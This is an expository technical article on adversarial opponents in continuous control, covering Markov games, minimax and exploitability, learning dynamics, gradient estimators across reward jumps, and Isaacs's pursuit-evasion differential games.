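# Adversarial opponents in continuous control: what a competing agent does to the environment, and how robust policies handle it

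## Two controllers acting on one system

Control theory is the study of how to choose the inputs to a physical system, moment by moment, so that the system behaves as its designer wants. For example, a controller can hold an aircraft level or keep a legged robot on its feet. In continuous control, the inputs are real numbers, such as a joint torque, a rotor's thrust or a steering angle, rather than choices from a short list, such as the legal moves in chess. The standard problem has one controller, and its surroundings have no aims of their own.

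In an adversarial control problem, two agents act on the same physical system, and one gains where the other loses. A defender steps into the gap a player is running for, or a rival car moves across the track. Engineers use the same model when no rival exists. To make a drone withstand gusts, they suppose that a hostile agent picks the wind, within stated limits, and design for the worst choice it could make. Gusts and rivals therefore share a body of theory, although only a rival can watch, learn and bluff.

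### State, policy and value

With time running in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the system obeys

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t)).

The state x(t) contains everything about the present that affects what happens next, typically the positions and velocities of both bodies. The controlled agent, whose behaviour the designer chooses, applies the action u(t). The opponent applies d(t), and where there is no opponent, d(t) stands for a disturbance such as wind or a push. The function f describes the physics. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for a four-legged robot that has to stay safe while something tugs at it. If the outcome also depends on chance, a probability distribution over next states replaces f, as in *Taming the Adversary* (2026).

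A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. Game theorists call a policy without randomness "pure" and one with randomness "mixed". Here π is the controlled agent's policy and μ is the opponent's. At each step the controlled agent receives a reward r(x, u, d), and its return is the sum of these rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and one can read it as the probability that the game continues for another step. J(π, μ) is the expected return when the two agents follow these policies, and the value function V(x) is the expected return from state x when both sides follow given policies or play optimally. Safety problems often replace the sum with a minimum. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), for instance, V is the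 smallest future safety margin that an optimal controller can maintain despite the disturbance.

In a zero-sum game, the opponent receives −r. This is an idealisation (two racing drivers both lose if they crash), but it is the right one for analysing the worst case.

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, modeled two opponents acting in a system whose state changes. Both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time, and the two choices together determine the reward and the probability of each next state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe this as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley also proved that the zero-sum version has an equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. Four decades later, Michael Littman brought the model into machine learning under the name Markov game, in *Markov games as a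 framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. He writes in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that a kind of video game called "sumo" prompted the work.

### A runner and a blocker

A small game shows most of what makes opponents difficult. A runner picks a point u in the interval [-1, 1] at which to cross a line. A blocker picks a position d in the same interval and can reach 0.5 to either side, so the runner passes if |u − d| exceeds 0.5. The runner earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and the game lasts one step.

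If the blocker sees u before moving, it can copy it by setting d = u, and the runner never passes. If the runner sees d first, it can choose u = -1 when d is zero or positive and u = 1 when d is negative. Either choice is at least one unit from d, so the runner always passes. The bodies and their reach are the same in both cases, so the change in the result from 0 to 1 is due only to who moves second.

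Now suppose the runner and blocker choose simultaneously. A player who always picks the same number loses to an opponent who knows it, so neither can settle on one. Suppose the runner chooses -1 or 1 with equal probability. The blocker must stand at -0.5 or lower to stop a run at -1, and at 0.5 or higher to stop a run at 1. No position stops both, so the runner passes with probability at least 1/2.

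Standing at -0.5 lets the blocker cover every crossing point from -1 to 0, and standing at 0.5 covers every one from 0 to 1. A blocker who chooses between these positions by tossing a fair coin therefore stops any run with probability at least 1/2. Since the runner can also guarantee getting through with probability at least 1/2, the value of the game is 1/2.

Spreading u evenly over the whole interval works as well for the runner as the coin, because the blocker can never cover more than half of it. The blocker, however, must use positions of exactly ±0.5. Positions of ±0.55 leave a gap at 0, and positions of ±0.45 leave both ends open. Because the payoff jumps at a distance of 0.5, an error of 0.05 in either direction lets the runner pass every time by choosing an uncovered point. The jump also causes problems for learning methods that follow gradients.

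Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2014), in *A Complete framework for ambush avoidance in realistic environments*, solve a larger, related game. A convoy crosses open ground where one ambusher is hiding, and each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. In their test case, the line midway between start and destination is seven ambush widths long. The convoy's best policy is to take each of seven paths equally often, so the ambusher succeeds one time in seven, compared with one time in two for the blocker in the runner's game, where the line is only two blocker widths long.

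### Best response, minimax, saddle point, exploitability

In game theory, a best response is a policy that does best against a fixed opponent. Against a blocker who always stands at 0.5, any crossing point below 0 is a best response and passes every time. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) note in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* that some pure (non-random) policy always does as well as any mix against a fixed opponent.

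A minimax policy is one whose worst result over all allowed opponents is as good as possible. It maximises, over π, the minimum of J(π, μ) over μ. (Control engineers usually minimise a cost, so their formulas have the min and the max the other way round.) The runner's coin toss is a minimax policy. Paired with the blocker's, it forms a saddle point, a pair (π*, μ*) from which neither side gains by changing alone:

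J(π, μ*) ≤ J(π*, μ*) ≤ J(π*, μ) for every π and μ.

In a zero-sum game a saddle point is the same thing as a Nash equilibrium.

A policy's exploitability is the value of the game minus what the policy earns against its best-responding opponent. A runner who always goes to 1 has an exploitability of 0.5. A runner who randomly goes to 1 seven times in ten has an exploitability of 0.2, since a blocker who always covers 1 stops all but three runs in ten. Kubíček and colleagues add up the shortfalls of both players, while *Student of Games* (2021) averages them, so figures from different papers need converting before they can be compared. A more serious difficulty is that nobody can compute the exact best response in most continuous problems. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) instead trains an opponent by reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning from rewards). That opponent may miss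 the worst attack, so the result is a lower bound on the true exploitability.

In a game of many steps, every state carries a one-step game of the runner-and-blocker sort. The immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state takes the place of pass-or-fail:

V(x) = max over p of min over d of E[ r(x, u, d) + γ V(f(x, u, d)) ],

where p is a probability distribution over the controlled agent's actions and E is the average when u comes from p. With finitely many actions, a linear program solves each of these one-step games, and Littman's learning algorithm, minimax-Q, runs one at every update. With continuous actions there is no list to run through, and even the existence of a solution takes an argument. *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (2022) collects the main theorems: a mixed equilibrium exists if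 the action sets are compact (closed and bounded, in the cases here) and the payoff is continuous, and for payoffs with jumps it exists under some further conditions. Some games played on an interval have no value at all. The runner's game has a jump, but there the two coin tosses settle the matter directly.

### Who observes what, and when

The three results of the runner's game, 0, 1/2 and 1, come from three orders of observation, and every worst-case claim assumes one of these orders. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) distinguishes alternating games, where the players take turns, from simultaneous ones, and works mainly with simultaneous games. Much of the safety literature uses alternating games instead. Wang and colleagues give the disturbance an "instantaneous information advantage" by letting it respond to u within the same step, and *Infinite-Horizon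 Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adopts the same order as a deliberately conservative setting.

That choice has two advantages. A guarantee against a better-informed opponent still holds against a worse-informed one, and when players move in turn, some pure policy always does at least as well as the best mixed one, so the designer doesn't need to randomize. But the choice can be far too pessimistic. In the runner example, it implies that crossing is hopeless, when the runner could have an even chance.

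Which order fits depends on sensors, reaction times and inertia. Wind does not respond to a rotor command, but a defender sees the runner lean, a fraction of a second late. An opponent can also predict where a heavy body is going from its momentum, which is part of the state the opponent sees. Once the runner is moving fast toward 1, the rest of the game resembles the one in which the blocker sees u. In many continuous-time pursuit games, the order within an instant makes no difference.

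When the players really do choose simultaneously, the best policy may have to be random, which standard tools for continuous control handle badly. *Taming the Adversary*, like many papers on robust learning, gives both players deterministic policies. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, object that such methods search for a pure equilibrium that might not exist, and they train probability distributions over whole policies instead. They claim that this makes training more stable, but leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is the better goal. Learning algorithms that do randomise usually draw the action from a single bell curve. An even spread would be enough for the runner, but the blocker needs two exact positions. Kubíček and colleagues point out that one bell curve can never approximate an even mix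 of -1 and 1, and they use a weighted set of several.

A robot that randomises its movements must also choose how often to do so. If it chose afresh between left and right at every control step, it would mostly switch back and forth. *Learning Mixed Strategies in Trajectory Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2022) randomises over whole planned trajectories. It tests this in a simulated game of tag between two point masses in a pentagonal arena. The score is roughly the average distance between the players, which the evader tries to maximise. When both players replanned during the game, an evader with a single plan scored 0.903 against a pursuer with a single plan. An evader that mixed between plans scored 1.463 against the same kind of pursuer and 1.360 against one that also mixed. These averages come from five starting positions, and the opponents were all variants of one planner,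 but the evader's gain from mixing is large compared with the reported error of less than 0.01.

### Three kinds of unknown opponent

A designer seldom knows what the opponent will do, and "unknown" covers three situations that call for different methods.

The least informative model of the opponent is a bounded disturbance, where the designer assumes only that d lies in a known set D. A natural response is a worst-case policy, which plans for the most damaging d. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) argues for treating safety as a game because this also protects against every milder d. The guarantee covers only disturbances in D, so D must be large enough to include the strongest ones, but if it is too large, there may be no safe action left to take.

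An opponent may also follow a fixed policy that the controlled agent does not know. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, states the classical result that when the other players use fixed policies that depend only on the state, the remaining player faces an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent in an environment with fixed probabilities. The agent can learn those probabilities and play a best response, which may earn much more than the value of the game. But that response may do badly if the opponent's policy differs from the one the agent learned to play against.

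Littman's experiment shows how large that danger can be. It used a simple soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid, which is not continuous control, but the same reasoning applies. Ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's choices, trained one policy against an opponent that moved at random. The policy won 99.4% of games against that opponent, 26.1% against a hand-written one, and none against a challenger trained specifically to defeat it. A second Q-learning policy, trained against another learner of the same design, won 76.3% against the hand-written opponent but also won no games against its own challenger. The better of two minimax-Q policies won only 53.7% against the hand-written opponent but still won 37.5% against its challenger. An exact minimax policy would break even in this game, so the learned policy still fell short of minimax after a million steps of training. Littman attributes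 the Q-learning policies' zero scores largely to predictability, since every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

An opponent may also learn, or otherwise change its policy in response to the controlled agent's. Its past behaviour is then weak evidence of what it will do next, and can be deliberately misleading. A blocker might stand at 0.5 for twenty rounds, wait until the runner has learned to go to -1, and then step across. Littman warned in 1994 that any agent that keeps adapting is in principle open to an opponent who first teaches it a bad habit and then exploits it. A runner that chooses its side by tossing a fair coin avoids this problem, and passes at least half the time on average whatever the blocker has learned, provided that the blocker cannot see or predict the toss. However, it also passes only half the time against a blocker who never leaves 0.5, while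 a runner that trusted the pattern would always pass. The coin does benefit from some other mistakes, such as standing at 0, where the blocker stops neither run.

Researchers have brought six kinds of evidence to these problems. Exact solutions show who wins a particular idealised game, and mathematical guarantees cover whole classes of simple models, linear or finite. Numerical computation finds the safe states of systems with a handful of variables. Larger systems are studied through simulation experiments, where the opponent is also trained and may be weaker than the true worst case, and through attacks on finished controllers, which can expose a weakness but cannot prove that none remains. Races and matches between physical machines test the whole system together, but only against the opponents that took part.

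## What an opponent does to randomness, stationarity and gradients

An opponent with a fixed, deterministic policy adds no randomness to an environment, and one with a smooth policy preserves every derivative. The common shorthand that adding an opponent makes an environment stochastic and non-differentiable is therefore not true in general. It also omits a problem that a learning opponent does cause, which is that the controlled agent's environment keeps changing during training.

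### A fixed opponent is part of the environment

Suppose the opponent's policy μ never changes and depends only on the current state. Averaging over its actions gives the transition probabilities that the controlled agent experiences:

P_μ(x' | x, u) = Σ_d μ(d | x) P(x' | x, u, d),

with an integral in place of the sum when d is continuous. Averaging r(x, u, d) in the same way gives the expected reward. Together they define the Markov decision process of Neyman's classical result, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that its optimal policies are exactly the best responses to μ. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) applies the same reduction from the attacker's side. Once a trained victim's policy is frozen, an attacker has a single-agent problem to solve, and can learn by trial and error without knowing how the victim works.

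This induced process is deterministic if the physics and μ both are, because the next state is then f(x, u, μ(x)). For example, a blocker who always stands at 0.5 is as predictable as a wall, but one who tosses a coin to decide where to stand makes the process random, because the same crossing point sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

A deterministic opponent can also look random if it acts on something that the controlled agent doesn't observe. For example, suppose a blocker alternates between 0.5 and -0.5. A runner with no memory of earlier rounds meets each position half the time, as if the blocker were tossing a coin, but one who remembers the last round can always pass by running to the side where the blocker last stood. In Garrido-Merchán's terms, the opponent's memory belongs in the state. A controlled agent that cannot observe that memory faces a partially observable decision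 process, in which past observations carry useful information.

Imperfect sensors have a similar effect. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, work out the averages for agents that see only noisy or incomplete observations. An opponent that applies a fixed rule to a noisy observation behaves, as a function of the true state, like an opponent that randomises. When the controlled agent cannot see the full state, what it can infer from an observation depends on how often each state occurs, which depends on both policies. The transition probabilities between observations can therefore shift when the controlled agent changes its own behaviour, even if the opponent's policy stays fixed.

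### A learning opponent changes the problem

In the earlier example, when the blocker moves from 0.5 to -0.5, the return of a runner who still goes to -1 falls from 1 to 0. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that other agents' updates alone can change an agent's expected return, which removes the convergence guarantees of single-agent learning. Garrido-Merchán adds that more data does not solve this, because the values the agent is trying to learn change as the opponent learns. Old experience also becomes outdated, since it came from a pair of policies that no longer exists.

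A high return against a training partner can be misleading, as in Littman's soccer experiment. In a two-state game that Garrido-Merchán solves by hand, the first player earns 6.711 under one fixed pair of policies, which exceeds the game's value of 4.737 because the second player responds badly.

The physics stays the same throughout. Given the state and both actions, the probabilities P(x' | x, u, d) do not depend on how either agent chose its action. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) builds a learning method on this fact. Many algorithms for continuous control train a policy using a critic, a learned estimate of the return from a state and an action. This method gives each agent a critic that takes every agent's actions as input. Each critic is used only during training, so the finished policy needs only the agent's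 own observations.

In the runner's one-step game, this removes the problem completely. A critic that takes both actions as input has to learn that the return is 1 when |u − d| exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, which stays true however the blocker's policy changes. If the critic took only u as input, it would have to learn the probability of passing, which changes every time the blocker's policy does.

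This remedy only partly works in longer games, because the value of the next state depends on how the opponent will play, so the critic's target still changes when the opponent's policy does. When Lowe and colleagues update the critic, they compute the opponent's next action from its current policy. If that policy is unavailable, they fit a model of it to the actions they observe. In a cooperative test, agents with these approximate models reached the same success rate as agents with access to the true policies, although some of the models fitted poorly.

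They compared their method with DDPG, a standard algorithm in which each agent's critic sees only that agent's own action. In a simulated two-dimensional chase, slower predators cooperated to catch a faster prey. Predators trained with the joint critic hit DDPG-trained prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG-trained predators hit prey trained with the joint critic 10.3 times. The result favours the joint critic, but it comes from three random seeds and opponents from the same experiment, and it does not measure how either side would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

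Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, after convergence, a joint critic and a one-action critic give the policy the same gradient on average, but the joint critic's gradient is noisier. Against a coin-tossing blocker, for example, the one-action critic assigns a run to 1 its average return of 1/2, while the joint critic assigns it 0 or 1 depending on the toss. Their agents were cooperative, but the averaging step does not use the shared reward, so the result should also hold between opponents. The joint critic's advantage must therefore come before the critics converge, while policies are still changing. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the choice as a trade-off between a less biased critic and a less noisy policy gradient.

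The joint critic also needs to know d. A simulator can supply it, but a racing car's sensors can measure a rival's position but not its motor torques. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) studies the case in which the opponent's actions stay hidden. To the learner, an arbitrary opponent is equivalent to a sequence of changing decision processes, so the algorithm restarts learning when it detects signs of a change. This suits an opponent that rarely changes policy, because the environment is nearly stationary between changes. An opponent that adjusts after every game leaves the learner little time to use what it has learned.

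Worst-case training creates the same difficulty even when the designer controls both sides. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* that the controller, the disturbance and the value estimate learn from one another at once, so errors in one can cause errors in the others.

### Why gradient steps can circle a solution

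Two learners can fail to settle even when there is no noise and every function is smooth. Let the controlled agent choose a number u to maximise J(u, d) = ud, while the opponent chooses d to minimise it. The saddle point is (0, 0). The slope of J is d in the direction of u, and u in the direction of d. If both sides take a gradient step of size η at the same time, then

u_new = u + ηd and d_new = d − ηu.

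Squaring and adding gives

u_new² + d_new² = (1 + η²)(u² + d²).

With η = 0.1, every step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1.01. The pair circles (0, 0) about once every 63 steps and ends each lap roughly 37% further out. A smaller step slows the outward drift but never reverses it. If the actions have limits, the pair eventually reaches them.

Small changes to the updates greatly change the pair's path. If the opponent moves second and responds to u_new, the pair stays on a closed curve around the solution, and the average of the points it visits tends to (0, 0). In the extragradient method, each side takes a trial step, measures the slope there, and then applies that slope from its original position. With η = 0.1, each update multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 0.9901, so the pair spirals inward. Garrido-Merchán lists extragradient among the methods with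 a convergence theorem for "monotone" games, including this one.

Penalizing each side's effort also works. If the controlled agent's penalty is 0.05u² and the opponent's is 0.05d², the game becomes J = ud − 0.05u² + 0.05d². Each ordinary simultaneous step then multiplies the squared distance by the same factor, 0.9901. Control engineers often include such penalties anyway, to save energy or protect motors. Here the penalties leave the saddle point at (0, 0), but in general they can move it.

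Garrido-Merchán concludes that reporting the last saved policy is a mistake in zero-sum games whose only equilibrium is mixed. In these games, plain self-play (training an agent against a copy of itself or a partner that learns alongside it) orbits the equilibrium, and the average of the policies converges but the latest policy does not. Averaging the weights of two neural networks doesn't generally average their behaviour, so one practical substitute is to store earlier policies and draw one at random for each game, as some self-play systems do with past opponents.

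Learning can follow a more complicated path than a circle. Barfuss and Mann model learners that update from exact averages, which removes all sampling noise. In a zero-sum game with several states, the learning process was chaotic when the agents saw the full state, and limiting what they saw could stabilise it. An opponent's behaviour can therefore look erratic during training even when the learning process contains no randomness.

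### When a derivative survives

A smooth opponent keeps a smooth system smooth. If π and μ are both deterministic and differentiable, a small change in the current state changes the next one by the factor

f_x + f_u π_x + f_d μ_x,

where subscripts denote derivatives. The opponent adds the last term, which is its reaction to the state multiplied by the effect of its action. Differentiability can fail because of contact between bodies or a win-or-lose score, or because the opponent jumps from one response to another. In a further case, the derivative may exist but the designer cannot compute it, since the opponent is a person, another team's robot or a program that only returns actions.

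Planning for the worst case might seem to make matters worse, since the opponent's response changes whenever the policy does. Let θ be the parameters of the controlled agent's policy, and let

φ(θ) = min over d in D of J(θ, d)

be its worst-case return, where d may stand for a whole sequence of actions or a policy. Danskin's theorem, an envelope theorem, says when φ has a gradient. Suppose D is compact, and J and its gradient in θ are continuous in θ and d together. Then wherever the worst response d* is unique,

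∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ J(θ, d*).

The designer can find the worst response, hold it fixed, and differentiate as if it would never change.

For example, suppose J(u, d) = ud + d²/2, with both actions between -1 and 1. The opponent minimizes J by choosing d* = −u, which gives φ(u) = −u²/2 and a slope of −u. Differentiating J with respect to u while holding d* fixed gives d*, which is also −u. The two slopes match because J is flat in d at its minimum, so a small change in the opponent's response has no first-order effect. If the search for d* stops early and returns −u + e, the computed slope is wrong by e, so training against a weak opponent gives a wrong gradient as well as an optimistic score.

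If d* is a policy, the opponent still reacts to the state when d* is held fixed, so differentiating along the trajectory requires the term f_d μ_x. That term is absent if d* is a fixed sequence of pushes.

The gradient may not exist where two of the opponent's responses are equally bad for the agent. Suppose the blocker must stand at -0.5 or 0.5, and a runner at position u between them wants to be as far as possible from the nearer one. The worst-case distance rises with slope 1 until u = 0, then falls with slope -1 because the blocker switches sides. The best point between the two positions is u = 0, where Danskin's theorem still gives the slope in each direction but there is no single gradient. Worst-case optima typically fall at such kinks, because a design can usually be improved against one threat until another becomes equally serious. Gradient ascent with a fixed step then jumps back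 and forth across the kink, while shrinking steps let it settle. Value functions in pursuit games have similar kinks at states where the pursuer has two equally good ways to go.

Danskin's theorem depends on the opponent minimising the same J that the controlled agent maximises. If the opponent has some other goal, small changes in its response change J to first order, so the gradient of J must include the derivative of that response. *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization* (2021) gives an example in which gradient descent fails when the inner and outer goals differ. The outer problem is to minimise (x − s₁)² + 4(y − s₂)², where s₁ and s₂ are chosen to maximise (s₁ + s₂)(−3x + y + 2), with s₁ between 0 and 3 and s₂ between 0 and 5. When −3x + y + 2 changes sign, the inner choice jumps between (0, 0) and (3, 5). Gradient descent, using gradients from standard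 software, ended up cycling through points, none of which was a solution or even a stationary point. It still cycled after small changes to the problem and the starting points.

An agent can also differentiate through its opponent's learning. In the game J = ud, an opponent that takes a gradient step of size η will move to d − ηu, so the agent can maximise u(d − ηu), whose slope is d − 2ηu, instead of ud. With η = 0.1 for both sides, the extra term turns the outward spiral into an inward one, and the squared distance shrinks by about 1% per step on average. However, the agent has to know the opponent's learning rule and step size. Garrido-Merchán classifies this approach, "opponent-learning awareness", as a heuristic without a convergence guarantee in games where the players' interests partly conflict. Under stated conditions, a theorem does support differentiating through an opponent that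 fully best-responds to a committed leader.

### Estimating a slope across a jump

A win-or-lose reward can give a gradient method no direction in which to improve. If the blocker is at 0, a runner aiming at 0.3 fails, and so does one aiming at 0.29 or 0.31. The slope of the reward at 0.3 is therefore 0, which gives no indication that the runner would succeed by aiming just beyond 0.5.

Noise can smooth the jump. Let the runner cross at u = θ + w, where θ is its aim and w is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.2. At θ = 0.3, it passes when w is above 0.2 or below -0.8, which happens with probability 0.159. This probability increases with θ at a slope of about 1.21, reaching 0.171 at θ = 0.31. Gradient ascent on the smoothed reward would correctly move the runner outward.

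There are two main ways to estimate such a slope from samples. A pathwise estimate averages the reward's derivative, R'(θ + w), over the samples. In a task with many steps, this means differentiating through the simulator along the whole trajectory. A score-function estimate averages R(θ + w)w/σ². It uses only outcomes, and gives more weight to directions of noise that led to high rewards. Subtracting a constant "baseline" from R leaves the estimate's average unchanged and can reduce its variance.

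Both estimates have the right average for a smooth reward, but they behave very differently for the runner's jump. The last column below gives the number of samples needed to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true slope.

| Estimate at θ = 0.3, σ = 0.2 | Average | Standard deviation of one sample | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise, with the jump | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
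| Pathwise, with a ramp 0.001 wide instead of the jump | 1.21 | 34.8 | About 83,000 |
| Score-function | 1.21 | 2.9 | About 590 |
| Score-function, baseline 0.159 | 1.21 | 2.5 | About 410 |

The ramp makes the reward continuous, so the pathwise average becomes correct, but only about one sample in 830 lands on the ramp, where the slope is 1,000. Nearly nine in ten batches of 100 samples miss the ramp entirely, so their average is exactly 0 and they show no variance. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) call this "empirical bias" in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* This bias matters in practice because simulators often replace hard contact and friction with steep but continuous approximations.

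An opponent's randomness can smooth the expected reward in the same way. If the runner crosses at exactly 0.3 and the blocker's position has a standard deviation of 0.2 around 0, the probability of passing is again 0.159 and its slope is about 1.21. The two halves of the shorthand therefore conflict here, since a stochastic opponent makes the expected reward differentiable. The pathwise estimate still fails, because the reward is flat for each individual blocker position. If the blocker instead chooses between two exact positions by coin toss, the expected reward still has jumps.

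The amount of noise also matters. With σ = 0.05, the runner aiming at 0.3 passes about once in 30,000 tries, and the slope falls to about 0.003. More noise lets an agent find successful actions further from its current one, but it also changes the game the agents are solving. Without noise, the blocker's best policy is to stand at exactly -0.5 or 0.5, each with probability 1/2. With a little symmetric noise added to both positions, a runner who goes to 1 passes 3/4 of the time instead of 1/2, because the blocker now covers that end only when it picks the right side and the noise moves it closer to the runner. Two agents that train with exploration noise may therefore reach a solution that is wrong once the noise is switched off.

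### Gradients through contact and long trajectories

Suh and colleagues tested the pathwise and score-function estimators on small simulated tasks. In one, a block pushed another block toward a goal through a spring-like contact. Learning was faster with the pathwise estimator when the spring was soft, and with the score-function estimator when it was 100 times stiffer. In a friction task, pathwise gradients improved the result quickly at first, then made it worse once the motion crossed a point where the object slid off. In a tennis-like task, a 21-parameter controller had to bounce balls to a target. When trained with pathwise gradients, it still missed many balls at the end of training. It succeeded with the score-function estimator, and slightly faster with a weighted mix of the two.

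Besides contact, long simulations also cause trouble, because a pathwise gradient multiplies together the factors by which each state affects the next. If these factors typically exceed 1, the product grows exponentially with the number of steps. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Gradients are Not All You Need* on Ant, a simulated four-legged walker. The variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps, even though the average return looked smooth. Training through all 400 steps failed despite an extensive search over settings. Cutting the gradient off after fewer steps produced walking only for a narrow range of cut-off lengths. PPO, a popular method based on score-function gradients, easily did better than all of these attempts.

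The growth depends on the policy as well as the body. When Metz and colleagues multiplied the initial policy's weights by 0.01, the gradients stayed under control. An opponent also affects the growth, through the term f_d μ_x. Suppose an error in the state shrinks by 5% per step when the controlled agent acts alone, and the opponent adds a push equal to 10% of the current error. The error then grows by 5% per step, and the derivative over 100 steps is about 130 instead of about 0.006. Although this opponent is smooth and deterministic, it makes long pathwise gradients far larger by destabilising the system.

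Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, tested which of these problems matters most in practice. They repeated the experiments of Suh and colleagues and confirmed the bias at jumps. They also examined inverse-variance weighting, which mixes the two estimates and gives more weight to whichever varies less. This rule fails at a true jump. In the runner's game, the pathwise samples are all 0, so they have no variance and receive all the weight. Suh and colleagues had added a safeguard against this, but Onoda and colleagues found that its threshold had to range from 0.005 to 100 million across tasks. Their own test falls back on the score-function estimate when outcomes vary much more than the slopes suggest, as they do for the runner, and it worked with the same setting across tasks.

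On standard walking and balancing tasks, however, they found that variance was the larger problem. To make the tasks harder for pathwise gradients, they made ground contact 10 times stiffer for Ant and 50 times stiffer for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Inverse-variance weighting, computed separately for each time step and each action, gave the best results on both without any test for jumps. On Ant, even a tuned version of the earlier safeguard did no better than plain weighting. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026), which trains controllers through a differentiable simulator, likewise identifies the smoothness of the reward and the size of the step-to-step derivatives as the main factors in whether exact gradients help.

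None of these gradient experiments included a second agent. Ant and Hopper earn reward continuously as they move, whereas a contest may give a single point for winning, which is much closer to the runner's jump. The finding that variance matters more than bias may therefore not hold in such contests. A designer can make it more likely to hold by also rewarding progress or distance, but the agents will then optimise that combined score, and the highest-scoring policy may not win most often.

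## Exact solutions of pursuit and blocking games

For a few contests, mathematicians can work out exactly who wins from each starting position, how long it takes, and what each side should do. These contests are differential games, in which two players steer a system that moves in continuous time. Rufus Isaacs began the theory at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked largely for the US military. According to *The Genesis of Differential Games in Light of Isaacs' Contributions* (Breitner, 2005), Isaacs sketched the basic ideas in a 1951 internal paper, *Games of Pursuit*, and summarised his research in four memoranda in 1954 and 1955. One of them, *Differential Games II* (1954), defines differential games.

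Outsiders could first read the theory in 1965, when Isaacs published *Differential Games*. In the preface, excerpted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, Isaacs says that combat problems were the original motive and admits that some readers will think it a heresy to leave out existence theorems. He worked through particular games instead, and others later supplied the proofs.

### From a short time step to an equation

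In continuous time the system obeys x' = f(x, u, d), where x' is the rate of change of the state. The controlled agent collects reward at the rate r(x, u, d), plus a final amount when the game ends. The value function V(t, x) now depends on the time t as well as the state x, and there is no discounting. Suppose the controlled agent picks u, the opponent responds with d, and both hold their actions for a short time h. Then, approximately,

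V(t, x) = max over u of min over d of [ h r(x, u, d) + V(t + h, x + h f(x, u, d)) ].

If V is differentiable, the last term is close to V(t, x) + h V_t + h ∇V·f, where V_t is the derivative with respect to time and ∇V is the gradient with respect to the state. Subtracting V(t, x) from both sides, dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives

0 = V_t + max over u of min over d of [ r(x, u, d) + ∇V·f(x, u, d) ].

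This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, or Isaacs's equation for short. The product ∇V·f is the rate at which motion changes the value. In a chase with no deadline, where the controlled agent tries to delay capture, r = 1, V_t = 0 and V is the time left until capture. Under optimal play, V then falls by one second per second.

V is zero at the moment of capture, so Isaacs started there and traced optimal paths backward in time. *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2015) gives the general equations for these paths.

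### When the order of moves does not matter

The derivation let the opponent see u before choosing d. If the opponent had to choose first, the min would come before the max. Isaacs's condition requires both orders to give the same result at every state, for any vector p in place of ∇V:

max over u of min over d of [ r + p·f ] = min over d of max over u of [ r + p·f ].

The condition holds whenever the two actions enter separately, so that f = f₁(x, u) + f₂(x, d) and r = r₁(x, u) + r₂(x, d). The bracket then splits into r₁ + p·f₁, which only u affects, and r₂ + p·f₂, which only d affects. Each player can optimise its own part without knowing the other's choice. Bernhard notes that pursuit games normally have this form because each player's action moves only its own vehicle.

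The order of moves mattered in the runner's game because the players jumped straight to their positions. A player who controls a velocity covers almost no distance in an instant, so an opponent who sees that velocity an instant early gains almost no advantage.

The condition can fail when the effect of one action depends on the other. Suppose the controlled agent advances at the rate (u − d)², with both actions between -1 and 1. An opponent who sees u sets d = u and holds the agent still. An opponent who must choose first does best with d = 0, and the agent then advances at rate 1. If neither sees the other's choice, the agent can choose between -1 and 1 by repeated coin tosses and advance at an average rate of 1 + d², which is at least 1. *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (2012) proves that randomising over ever shorter intervals restores a single value for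 a broad class of such games.

### Why optimal actions sit at their limits

Many actions enter the equation linearly. If a turn rate w between -1 and 1 appears in the bracket only as a·w, a player who wants the bracket large does best with w = 1 when a is positive and w = -1 when a is negative. Engineers call this choice of extreme values bang-bang control. For the same reason, a player who can move in any direction usually moves at full speed.

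Intermediate values of w can be best in two cases. The first is when a stays at zero along a stretch of the path. Its sign then does not determine the best w, and a middle value such as driving straight may be best. The second is when effort is penalized. If the added term is −w²/2, the best choice is w = a whenever a lies between -1 and 1. Linear-quadratic games, which have linear dynamics and squared penalties, therefore have smooth solutions.

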